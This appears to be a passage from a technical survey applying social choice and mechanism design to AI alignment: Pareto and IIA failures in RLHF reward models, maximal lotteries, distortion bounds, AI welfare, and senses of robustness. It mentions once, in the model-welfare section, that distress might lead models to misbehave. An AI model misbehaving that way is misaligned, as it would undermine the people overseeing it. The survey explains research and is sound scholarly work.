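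*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that a more flexible reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. The Pareto condition can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width (two or more) and suitable limits on its parameters. The counterexamples have to grow with the model, though. The one for polynomials of degree 2 uses 8 answers, and the one for degree 10 uses 112. The theorem therefore shows that these models can't guarantee the Pareto condition, but not how often large reward models violate it on ordinary data.

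Hollender and Kraiczy had more success by placing conditions on the data. Under some further assumptions, linear scores satisfy the Pareto condition if the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even then. They see this as a reason to choose comparisons more carefully, which a developer can do without abandoning standard training.

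Some developers have people or models judge answers against written principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and each principle can then count as a voter. A large group of evaluators will rarely be unanimous, so violating the Pareto condition may matter little in that case. But with only three principles, two answers will often rank the same way on all of them, and giving a higher reward to the answer that is worse on all three is plainly a mistake.

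Other recent work makes linear social choice easier to use. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the Pareto and majority conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model does, including on real data with missing comparisons and circular preferences. Running it efficiently on many answers is still an open problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues address the mismatch between a short list of candidates and a model's vast number of possible parameter settings. If people's utilities are weighted sums of features, a list with one number per feature, called the model's "impact", captures everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare. A developer can then treat the possible impacts as the candidates.

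### Conditions that share the name IIA

Three different conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

*Arrow's condition on groups* applies to two sets of ballots over the same options. If every person ranks x against y the same way in both sets, the group's ranking of x against y must also be the same in both.

*The consistency condition on one chooser* requires someone who picks x from a menu to pick x again when some of the other options are removed. A diner who orders fish when the choices are fish, steak and pasta shouldn't switch to steak because the pasta has run out. Economists know this as a form of the weak axiom of revealed preference.

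*Luce's condition on odds*, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, also compares menus, but it applies to choices that vary from one occasion to the next. It requires the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y to be the same on every menu that contains both, wherever that ratio is defined.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove how the last two are related. Luce's condition holds exactly when two things are true. First, the options a person chooses at least some of the time satisfy the consistency condition, in a version that allows for ties. Second, removing options from the menu only rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones. Written as a formula, each option x has a fixed weight α(x), and

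P(x chosen from menu A) = e^α(x) / (sum of e^α(y) over the options y in A that the person would ever choose from A)

Someone who never drinks water when coffee or tea is available, and picks coffee twice as often as tea, fits this formula. When all three are available, the probabilities are 2/3 for coffee, 1/3 for tea and 0 for water. If tea is unavailable, this person always picks coffee.

Consistency alone is much weaker than Luce's condition. A person who has some chance of choosing each option on every menu satisfies consistency, however much the odds change from one menu to the next.

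The theorem by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues doesn't connect Luce's condition to Arrow's impossibility theorem. It is easy to misread because Luce described his condition as a probabilistic version of Arrow's "famed principle" of IIA. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues identify that principle with the condition on one chooser, which Arrow discussed in other work. The economist Ray had already written in 1973 that Luce's condition "falls in a different category altogether" from Arrow's.

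### RLHF assumes IIA, and RLHF violates IIA

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that RLHF goes wrong because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that it goes wrong because it violates IIA. Both are right, because the first paper uses "IIA" for Luce's condition and the second uses it for Arrow's.

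| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same | Standard RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow's | People's rankings of other options | The group's order of x and y | Violates it |
| One chooser's consistency | The menu | The choice, if still available | The fitted model satisfies it by always picking the highest score |
| Luce's | The menu | The odds between x and y | The fitted model satisfies it by construction |

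In the colours example, the fitted scores satisfy Luce's condition while the procedure that produces them violates Arrow's. With scores of 0.31 for red and 0 for blue, the model puts the odds of red over blue at about 1.36 to 1 whether or not green is an option, as Luce's condition requires. But the scores depend on how evaluators rank green. If the 40% move green to the bottom of their ranking, a newly fitted model will put blue above red, which violates Arrow's condition.

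The two papers also disagree about whether IIA is desirable. Xu and colleagues think a better method would drop it because it is a false assumption about people, whereas Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat it as a standard of fairness that a better method would meet. Citing both for the claim that "RLHF has a problem with IIA" would therefore give developers contradictory advice.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain in an appendix that "IIA" refers to different properties in different fields. They define IIA by changing the ballots, as Arrow did, but their example tests it by removing green from the options. The group then chooses red from three colours and blue from two, which violates the one-chooser condition when it is applied to a whole group. RLHF fails both tests if the developer trains a new model each time the ballots or options change.

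### One short answer against three long ones

Luce's condition describes people's choices poorly when some options are nearly the same. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If "feline" is added as an option, the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so those words get 25% each while "dog" keeps its 50%. The odds of "dog" over "cat" therefore change from 1:1 to 2:1. A model with one fixed score per word has to keep those odds at 1:1, so it predicts a third for each word.

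Xu and colleagues tested how this affects a reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also acted as the evaluators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers it was shown.

When each training query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. When each query contained three answers from GPT-4 and still one from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

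As in the cat example, three similar GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A model that satisfies Luce's condition must therefore score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, by ln(30/23.3), or about 0.25 points. If the same evaluators compared the answers in pairs, they would put GPT-4 ahead by about 0.85 points.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a longer list into several pairs, though they caution that this may have flaws of its own. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the other three, doesn't help. Out of 100 queries, GPT-3.5 gets 30 × 3 = 90 wins over GPT-4, and GPT-4 gets 70 wins over GPT-3.5. The gap is ln(90/70), which is 0.25 again. Full rankings would work, because 70% of evaluators would rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer.

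The problem is worse when the model already writes mostly good answers. Xu and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two kinds of answers and one score for each kind. If the model writes the majority's favourite kind 80% of the time, and each query shows four of its answers, training will favour the minority's kind unless the majority is larger than about 66%.

For standard RLHF, these failures arise only with more than two answers per query, so most developers who use pairs avoid them. Some other training methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* aims to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can phrase in 100. The method makes each phrasing of the majority's idea 1.5 times as likely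 as each phrasing of the other idea, but the other idea has ten times as many phrasings, so the majority's idea appears only 13% of the time. Since a long answer can be phrased in more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers.

### How far real votes depart from Luce's condition

"Feline" is an extreme case because it means exactly the same as "cat". In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for milder cases in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model.

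Votes on pairs can test only a consequence of Luce's condition, that odds multiply, because testing the condition itself requires menus of more than two options. If A beats B two to one, and B beats C three to one, A should beat C six to one. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between closely related models break this rule. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Overall, votes between two versions of the same model were as lopsided as Bradley–Terry would predict for a score gap 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes of one generation, and 12% for other models from the same company. A likely explanation is that people compare two similar answers on the few details that differ, and so agree more about which is better.

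Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's condition directly by having language models choose among three answers. A near-copy took a disproportionate share of its votes from the answer it resembled, but the odds shifted by only about 10%, whereas "feline" doubled them. The effect was even smaller within a single prompt, and was clear for two of the four judges.

These violations matter little for ranking chatbots, and correcting for them barely changed the order of the leaderboard. They matter more to a company that wants to know how often the new version of its chatbot beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the violations might also matter for reward models, which often learn from comparisons between two answers by the same model.

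Language models can also violate IIA when they make choices themselves. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose among portfolios and measured how well they met six conditions of rational choice. They met IIA least well and transitivity almost perfectly. These results have no bearing on Arrow's theorem, because they involve a single chooser rather than a group whose preferences must be combined.

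### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*, a rule that may choose at random. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment beats it on average in majority comparisons. In the equivalent game, two players each name an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer wins the margin from the other. A player who draws from the maximal lottery can't lose on average, whatever the other player does.

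If one option beats all the others, the lottery chooses it with probability 1, so the colour would be blue. In Mishra's example, majorities run in a circle: x beats y by 10 points, y beats z by 50, and z beats x by 40. The maximal lottery then chooses x 50% of the time, y 40% and z 10%. Always choosing x against this lottery gains 10 × 0.4 and loses 40 × 0.1, for a net of zero, and the same is true of y and z.

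Randomness provides a way around Arrow's theorem. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that the rule that selects maximal lotteries is the only one that treats all voters alike and satisfies versions of IIA and the Pareto condition for lotteries. The result requires assumptions about how people rank lotteries as well as options. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that an existing training method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, aims at the maximal lottery. It trains a model to write answers that people prefer to those of an opponent trained to do the same.

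They tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which had to name its favourite colour. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons and trained one copy with RLHF and another with a method from the Nash family:

| Voters' rankings | RLHF | Maximal-lottery method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% B, R, G and 40% R, G, B | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| 60% B, R and 40% R, B | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
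| A three-way circle | One arbitrary colour (green) | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory, but the test was easy. The model had three words to choose from, and the maximal-lottery method could look up voters' preferences in the data. A real chatbot would need a second model to predict voters' preferences for answers that nobody has compared.

With endless possible answers, there may also be no single answer that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that there is always a smallest group of answers that each beat everything outside the group, and that a chatbot would do well enough by staying inside it. However, if majority preferences form enough cycles, that group could include nearly every answer. Rawat counts some of these links between voting rules and RLHF as preprint-level work, not settled practice.

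Blue also isn't obviously the better answer. It is the last choice of 40%, while red is nobody's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call RLHF's choice of red counterintuitive because a majority prefers blue, but a developer who wanted to avoid answers that many users dislike might well choose red. A maximal lottery depends only on how many people prefer one colour to another, so it would still pick blue if the 60% who prefer it hardly cared and the other 40% hated it.

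## Whose welfare is counted, and how it is measured

Someone who thinks an option would be better for a group than the one the majority prefers is making a judgment about welfare. The word has three meanings in work on AI. In social choice theory, welfare is the number that a *social welfare function* gives to an outcome, such as the sum of everyone's utilities. In philosophy and ordinary speech, a person's welfare is how well her life goes for her. "AI welfare" and "model welfare" refer to the interests of AI systems themselves, if they have any.

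Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to put up with insults for as long as a user likes. Users may rate it more highly, which raises welfare in the first sense, but a man who spends his evenings insulting it may still be worse off for having it. The ratings also can't show whether the insults are bad for the chatbot.

### The sum, the worst-off and the product

Suppose a chatbot can answer in three styles, which Anna and Ben value as follows:

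| Style | Anna | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The *Pareto criterion*, familiar from Arrow's theorem, ranks y above z because both people prefer it. It can't rank x against either, because Anna likes x best and Ben likes it least. A utilitarian adds up the utilities and picks x. The worst-off rule, often associated with John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the utility of whoever has least, and picks y. *Nash welfare*, the product of the utilities, is also highest at y, since it tends to favour even outcomes.

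Someone has to supply the numbers, and people's preferences don't settle them. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 5, or add 5 to each, they still describe exactly the same preferences, even over gambles. But the chosen style can change:

| Rule | Original numbers | Ben's times 5 | Ben's plus 5 | Square root of everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | x | y | x | y |
| Worst-off | y | x | x | y |
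| Product | y | y | x | y |

The sum requires a common unit, so that we can weigh a gain to Ben against a loss to Anna, but it doesn't matter where each person's zero lies. The worst-off rule requires knowing who is worse off than whom. Taking square roots changes the size of every gain but not the order of who has more, so this rule still picks y. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit. The Pareto criterion requires none of this, and ranks y above z in every column.

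Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to rules that don't compare one person's welfare with another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts how Amartya Sen showed that the limits change once a rule can use some of these comparisons, and how later economists worked out which rules each degree of comparability allows. A developer who knew everyone's utilities on a common scale could add them up, but a developer who has only clicks still faces Arrow's theorem, even if they say the system maximises the sum of utilities.

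The best-known argument for summing utilities is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's ranking of gambles meets the same consistency axioms as each person's, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, though, and multiplying Ben's utilities by 5 has the same effect as giving him five times the weight. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining such preferences are all sums and differ only in their implicit unit of utility.

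### A majority of 51%

Suppose 51% of evaluators prefer answer A to answer B by 0.02 units of utility, and 49% prefer B by 1 unit. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 51 to 49. But average utility is about 0.48 higher with B (0.49 × 1 − 0.51 × 0.02). A developer who reports that A "maximises welfare" because most evaluators preferred it has mistaken a count of people for a sum of utilities.

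The figure of 0.48 also depends on comparing how strongly different people care. One common convention rescales everyone's utilities so that each person's best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0. With only two answers, this makes all preferences equally strong, and A leads by 0.02. To conclude that B is better, we have to believe that the 49% really care fifty times as much.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

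People don't always pick the same answer from the same pair, and how often they switch gives some indication of how strongly they prefer one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to work out how much average utility a developer can lose by seeing only comparisons. They assume that each user's utility u for any answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the probability of picking an answer is proportional to e^(βu), where β again measures how reliably people pick what they prefer.

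If people pick the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. The 51% who prefer A hardly care, so at that value they click on A only 52% of the time, while the others click on B 99% of the time. A gets 27% of all clicks, and would get most of them only if β were above about 196.

Clicks still understate strong preferences, because the probability of picking the better answer levels off near 100%. With β = 4.6, widening the gap in utility from 0 to 0.5 raises that probability from 50% to 91%, but widening it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 8 percentage points.

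*Distortion* measures the resulting loss. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

Some loss is unavoidable when a developer gets only one comparison from each person, however many people take part. Suppose 10.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 89.5% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The special answer is worth 0.105 on average and each of the others only 0.045. But with β = 4.6, the clicks split evenly on every pair of answers, so the developer can't tell which answer is special. If there are many answers, a guess will almost always be wrong, and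 users will get less than half the value they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is close to 1 when β is near zero, 2.34 when β is 4.6, and about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it exactly. RLHF does worse, and so does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

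| Method | Model free to give any answer | Model must stay close to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | The formula above | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | Above the formula, and at most its square (5.5 at β = 4.6); at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

These results assume unlimited comparisons and a model that gives every user the same mix of answers to a prompt. In the right-hand column, the benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the original model.

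The exponential loss arises in examples like this one. With β = 4.6, suppose 96% of people value answer a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all comparisons include c. Both a and b usually lose to it, but b wins 4.9% of the time and a only 4.6%, so the reward model scores b higher. If the original model almost never writes c, and training can't move it far, RLHF is effectively choosing between a and b. It picks b, which is worth 0.04 on average, although a is worth 0.21. In a similar example with β = 10, a is worth about 600 times as much as b on average.

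Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model writes. They find that RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion when there is no mismatch, and that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore avoid much of this loss by asking people to compare answers from the model about to be trained.

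The symbol β in these bounds can mean something else in other papers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses η for the reliability of clicks and β for how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Putting that β into the formula for distortion would give a meaningless number.

The bounds also assume that everyone has the same β, which affects how much weight each person gets. Suppose Anna and Ben both value one answer at 1 and another at 0. Anna clicks on the better one 99% of the time, but Ben reads carelessly and does so only 73% of the time. Someone who assumed β = 4.6 for both would estimate the gap between Ben's two values as 0.22 instead of 1, so careful readers would count for more than careless readers with just as much at stake.

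### Whose average it is

In theoretical work on RLHF, "maximises welfare" usually means maximising average utility. Gölz and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both define welfare as this average, while Wojtowicz and colleagues use a weighted sum. Gölz and colleagues average over users, but Halpern and colleagues average over annotators, who may never use the chatbot. If a user asks how to build a bomb, neither average includes the user's neighbours unless they are also users or annotators.

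An average over all users can also hide what happens to some of them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. As the number of comparisons grows, the policy meets the same distortion bound as Nash learning for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

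A chatbot that knows each user's group can achieve a higher average utility than the best single answer does. In the 51% example, B gives an average of 0.49, but giving each user their group's favourite would give 0.50. The developer has to name the groups in advance, so a minority that nobody thought of gets no guarantee of its own.

A developer who cares about the worst-off also needs better data. With only one comparison per person, as with the 70 labels, the developer can't tell indifference from an even split between opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about people's utilities. The time people take to answer may also show how much they care. If the developer knows each person's utilities, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the weighted sum while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Protecting the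 worst-off person is a special case of this.

### Choices and how well a life goes

Even an average over the right people may not measure how well their lives go. In the 1970s, Sen objected to inferring welfare from choices, because people don't choose only for their own welfare. Sometimes they act out of what he called *commitment*, doing what they think is right even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Suppose a woman gives up her seat on a long train journey because she thinks she ought to. An economist who defines her welfare as whatever she chooses has to conclude that standing made her better off, and that nobody can ever choose to sacrifice their own welfare.

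Sen contrasted commitment with *sympathy*, in which another person's discomfort makes the woman on the train feel bad, so giving up her seat makes her feel better. An observer sees the same choice in both cases. Commitment also differs from Nadia's late-night television watching, which Nadia regrets by her own standards. The woman on the train would still give up her seat if she were better informed or had more self-control.

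This objection is especially important when people judge what should happen to others. Wojtowicz and colleagues use data on kidney allocation and trolley problems to measure the "welfare" that their methods produce. But the people who answer a trolley problem are not the ones whose lives are at stake in it. A system that follows their answers may respect their moral views, which is a reasonable goal, but a high score doesn't show that anyone is better off.

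### Why preferences don't show that a model has welfare

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that it is uncertain whether AI systems are, or will be, conscious or otherwise morally significant, and that people could make mistakes in both directions, by harming systems that matter or by caring for systems that don't. Some developers now investigate the question. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a "model welfare assessment". According to *Model Welfare*, a third-party summary, Anthropic does this work because models may have experiences that matter in themselves and because distress may lead them to misbehave. The second reason would apply even if only people's welfare counted.

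Much of the evidence is about preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose as they move around a virtual environment, and finds that the two generally agree. It treats satisfied preferences as a sign of welfare because many theories link them. The consistent task choices that Wang and colleagues found are dispositions to choose, and inferring welfare from them requires another premise, that things can go well or badly for the chooser. Nobody doubts this about people, so Sen could dispute how closely their choices track their welfare while assuming they have some, but the premise is disputed for AI systems. A chess program ranks moves consistently and will give up a pawn for a better position, but few people think that losing is bad for it. Agreement between a model's statements and its choices doesn't establish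 the premise either, because training shapes both.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents, which combine a language model with memory and planning, have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. Part of their case is about whether these agents have beliefs and desires, because if a life goes well to the extent that desires are satisfied, evidence of genuine desires is evidence of wellbeing. But according to the forum post *AI welfare research needs basic science*, the most common view is that a being must be conscious to matter morally. On that view, preferences are relevant only if they are a sign of consciousness.

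*AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues, has the same main title as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper but makes a weaker claim. Ren, Li and colleagues measure "functional wellbeing", meaning that models behave as though some things are good for them and others bad. They add that current systems are not necessarily conscious. Citing their paper as evidence that AI systems have wellbeing would confuse it with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's.

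Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) criticise all such measurements in their position paper *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*. They take no position on whether AI systems could have inner states that matter. They argue that nobody can independently check a welfare score, so any restrictions on AI systems should rest on harms that outsiders can verify.

Training makes a model's welfare harder to measure because it can change the model's preferences. If welfare were just the satisfaction of preferences, a developer could raise a model's welfare by training it to like whatever work it gets. Most people would object to treating a human worker that way, because they think her life can go badly even if she has learned to want it. To say whether the same is true of a model, one would need to know what its welfare consists of apart from its preferences.

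### If AI systems count

Including AI systems in the welfare sum could change the result even if they probably have no welfare. The forum post *Principles for AI welfare research* argues that digital beings may become so numerous that their total expected welfare is large, even if each has only a small chance of having a small amount of welfare. Suppose a change raises the welfare of 1,000 people by 0.1 each, for a total gain of 100, but lowers the welfare of each of a million running copies of a model by 0.01, if they have welfare. If the chance that they do is 1%, the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100, which cancels the gain. This calculation counts each copy separately, and the loss would be negligible if the model counted only once.

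Comparisons wouldn't help much in finding a common unit for people and models. Developers can adjust how randomly a language model picks its words, and with the randomness turned off, it normally makes the same choice every time. If we assumed the same β for models as for people, this consistency would make a slight preference look extremely strong. A developer could also add voters by running more copies of a model.

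The existing distortion bounds don't cover the AI system's welfare, because they average only over users. A policy with a distortion of 1 gives users the highest possible average welfare, whatever it does to the AI system. The Pareto criterion could count the AI system without comparing its welfare with people's, but it would then settle fewer questions. If every user prefers the endlessly patient chatbot, introducing it is a Pareto improvement when only users count, but not when the chatbot also counts and the insults are bad for it.

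## What a robust design is robust against

The distortion bounds hold only if everyone clicks with the same reliability, and most guarantees in economics and AI rest on some assumption of this kind. Researchers in both fields call a design "robust" if its guarantee survives a change in the assumptions. They have different changes in mind, though, so a reader has to find out what may change, who picks the change and what remains true afterwards:

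| Sense of "robust" | What may change | Who picks the change | What remains true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust mechanism design | What participants believe about each other | Nobody; all beliefs have to work | The intended outcome |
| Worst-case design | The environment, within a set the designer has chosen | An imagined opponent | A minimum average payoff |
| Algorithms with advice | The advice | An imagined opponent | A limit on the loss compared with the best result |
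| Adversarial robustness | A classifier's input, slightly | An attacker | The correct label |
| Robustness to shifted data | The mix of inputs | Nobody; the world differs from the training data | Accuracy, as measured in tests |
| Robust goals | The situation an AI system acts in | Nobody, or a tester | The goal the system pursues |

### Beliefs about the other participants

The auction where the winner pays half of her report is only Bayesian incentive compatible, so the seller has to know what the buyers believe about each other. In 1985 the economist Robert Wilson objected to assuming such knowledge, and economists now call his objection Wilson's critique (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*).

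Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, agree that designers assume "too much common knowledge". They look for mechanisms that produce the intended outcome whatever participants believe about each other, including about each other's beliefs. A natural way to seek this is to require the *ex post* condition, under which honesty is best for each participant whatever the others' types are, as long as the others report honestly. In the working-paper version, they show that the two requirements are equivalent when the designer wants exactly one outcome for each combination of types, but not in general. They differ, for example, in some settings where the payments have to balance. If each participant's value depends only on their own type, Bergemann and Morris find that the ex post condition amounts to strategyproofness.

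The two conditions differ when one participant's information matters to another. Suppose Anna and Ben both inspect the painting. Anna's impression of it is 10 and Ben's is 7, and each values the painting at their own impression plus half of the other's, which makes it worth 13.50 to Anna. Whoever reports the higher impression wins and pays one and a half times the lower report. If both are honest, Anna pays 10.50 and gains 3, and no other report would gain her more. But if Ben's impression is 1 and he reports 9, she pays 13.50 for a painting worth 10.50 to her. This auction is robust to anything Anna might believe about Ben's impression, but not to his lying about it.

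A designer who insists on robustness to all beliefs may give up some outcomes. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) treats strategyproof voting rules as a hedge for a planner who doesn't know what voters believe, but adds that learning about those beliefs can enlarge the set of outcomes that incentive-compatible mechanisms achieve.

Han and colleagues design for a limited range of possibilities. In their example, a mechanism uses peer prediction to pay people for labeling images. It estimates how the labelers' observations are related and sets payments so that honesty is best for every relationship close to the estimate. As reports accumulate, the mechanism can use a narrower range and pay less. The true relationship stays within the range with high probability, but if it doesn't, the labelers may have a reason to lie.

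### Advice that may be wrong

Computer scientists give "robust" a different meaning when they study algorithms that receive advice. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) use the example of large retailers such as Zara, whose store managers predict demand for the items they sell. There is evidence that managers have misreported when a popular item was scarce. Head office may also have its own rough estimate, which can serve as advice.

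A mechanism is *α-consistent* if its total error is at most α times the lowest possible when the advice is right. It is *β-robust* if its total error is at most β times the lowest possible however bad the advice is. To choose a single number, Balkanski and Zhu add copies of the advice to the reports and take the median. For any γ above 0 and up to 2, their mechanism is (1 + γ)-consistent and (1 + 4/γ)-robust:

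| γ | Limit if the advice is right | Limit if the advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (ignores the advice) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

They prove that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can offer a noticeably better trade-off when there are many participants.

The three evaluators wanted answers of 2, 4 and 9 paragraphs. With γ = 1, the mechanism adds one copy of the advice to their reports. If the advice is 4, the result is 4. If the advice is 100, any number between 4 and 9 is a median of 2, 4, 9 and 100, and the mechanism picks the largest, 9. The total distance from what the evaluators want then rises from 7 to 12, about 1.7 times the minimum, and advice above 100 would not increase it further.

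This kind of robustness is separate from strategyproofness. A mechanism that always follows the advice is strategyproof, but its error has no limit. Balkanski and Zhu also use "robust" in a second sense when they describe earlier strategyproof algorithms as "robust to strategic data sources", and only that sense fits strategyproof RLHF.

A useful trade-off isn't always available. Balkanski and Zhu prove that a deterministic strategyproof mechanism choosing among three or more ways of labeling the same data can't gain substantially from good advice without risking unlimited error from bad advice.

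### Paying a share of the output

The landowner with the weedy lake lost heavily because her contractor knew of an action she didn't. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asks what contract a principal should offer if she knows some of the agent's actions and suspects there are others. She can't put probabilities on the others, so she judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could earn her, whatever other actions the agent has.

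Suppose the principal pays the agent a share α of the output. Output is never negative, and she can't fine him. A known action would give him V on average, net of its cost.

1. The agent may choose an action she has never heard of, but it must give him at least V, because he could have chosen the known one.
2. No action has a negative cost, so his average pay is also at least V.
3. His pay is α times the output, so the output averages at least V/α.
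4. She keeps a share 1 − α of the output, which is at least V(1 − α)/α.

If the known action yields 100 and costs the agent 25, a half share gives him a payoff of V = 50 − 25 = 25, and the principal's guarantee is 25 × 0.5/0.5 = 25. She keeps 50 if he takes the known action. But he might also know an action that costs nothing and yields 51. He would prefer it because it earns him 25.50, and she would also keep 25.50.

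| Agent's share | V | She keeps, with the known action | Her guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.50 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.33 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.75 |

A principal who was certain that the agent had no other actions would offer 25%. But at that share, the agent would switch to an unknown action that cost nothing and yielded 1, if he had one, and she would be left with 0.75. For a known action with average output E and cost c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)².

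Carroll's main theorem is that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best share does. The proof takes an arbitrary contract and improves it. Suppose a contract pays the agent 50 for any output of 60 or more, and nothing otherwise. If he takes the known action, it pays him the same as the half share. But he may also know a free action that yields 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. On average, that action earns him just over 25 and leaves the principal with about 5.

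A contract that gives the agent a 5/6 share of output also pays 50 for an output of 60 and never pays less than the old contract, so V rises from 25 to 58.33. For every 50 she pays him, she still keeps at least 10. Her guarantee therefore rises from 5 to 58.33 × 10/50 = 11.67, and she can raise it further by choosing the best share. Carroll shows that a suitable straight line exists for any contract that guarantees her something worthwhile. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it, because it costs her money without affecting what the agent does.

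The theorem compares contracts that the principal fixes in advance. Carroll suspected that the principal could get a better guarantee by choosing between contracts at random, and later work proved this.

Worst-case design is also a jangle. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Russian tradition that judges rules by their "maximum guaranteed result", a term from work Yuri Germeier published in the 1970s. The tradition developed alongside Western mechanism design, and in the early years neither cited the other.

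### What Carroll's guarantee needs

Output must have a known minimum. Suppose it can fall to −1,000, and the agent gets half of any positive output but bears none of the losses. He may know a free gamble that yields 200 with probability 0.3 and −1,000 otherwise. It earns him 30 on average, more than the 25 he would otherwise get, but the principal loses 670 on average.

For a different minimum, Carroll's contract pays a share of output above that minimum. With a minimum of −1,000, the best share is about 15%, so she would pay him 166 for the known action's output of 100. Even this contract guarantees only that her average loss won't exceed about 207, so she shouldn't hire him if she can walk away at no cost.

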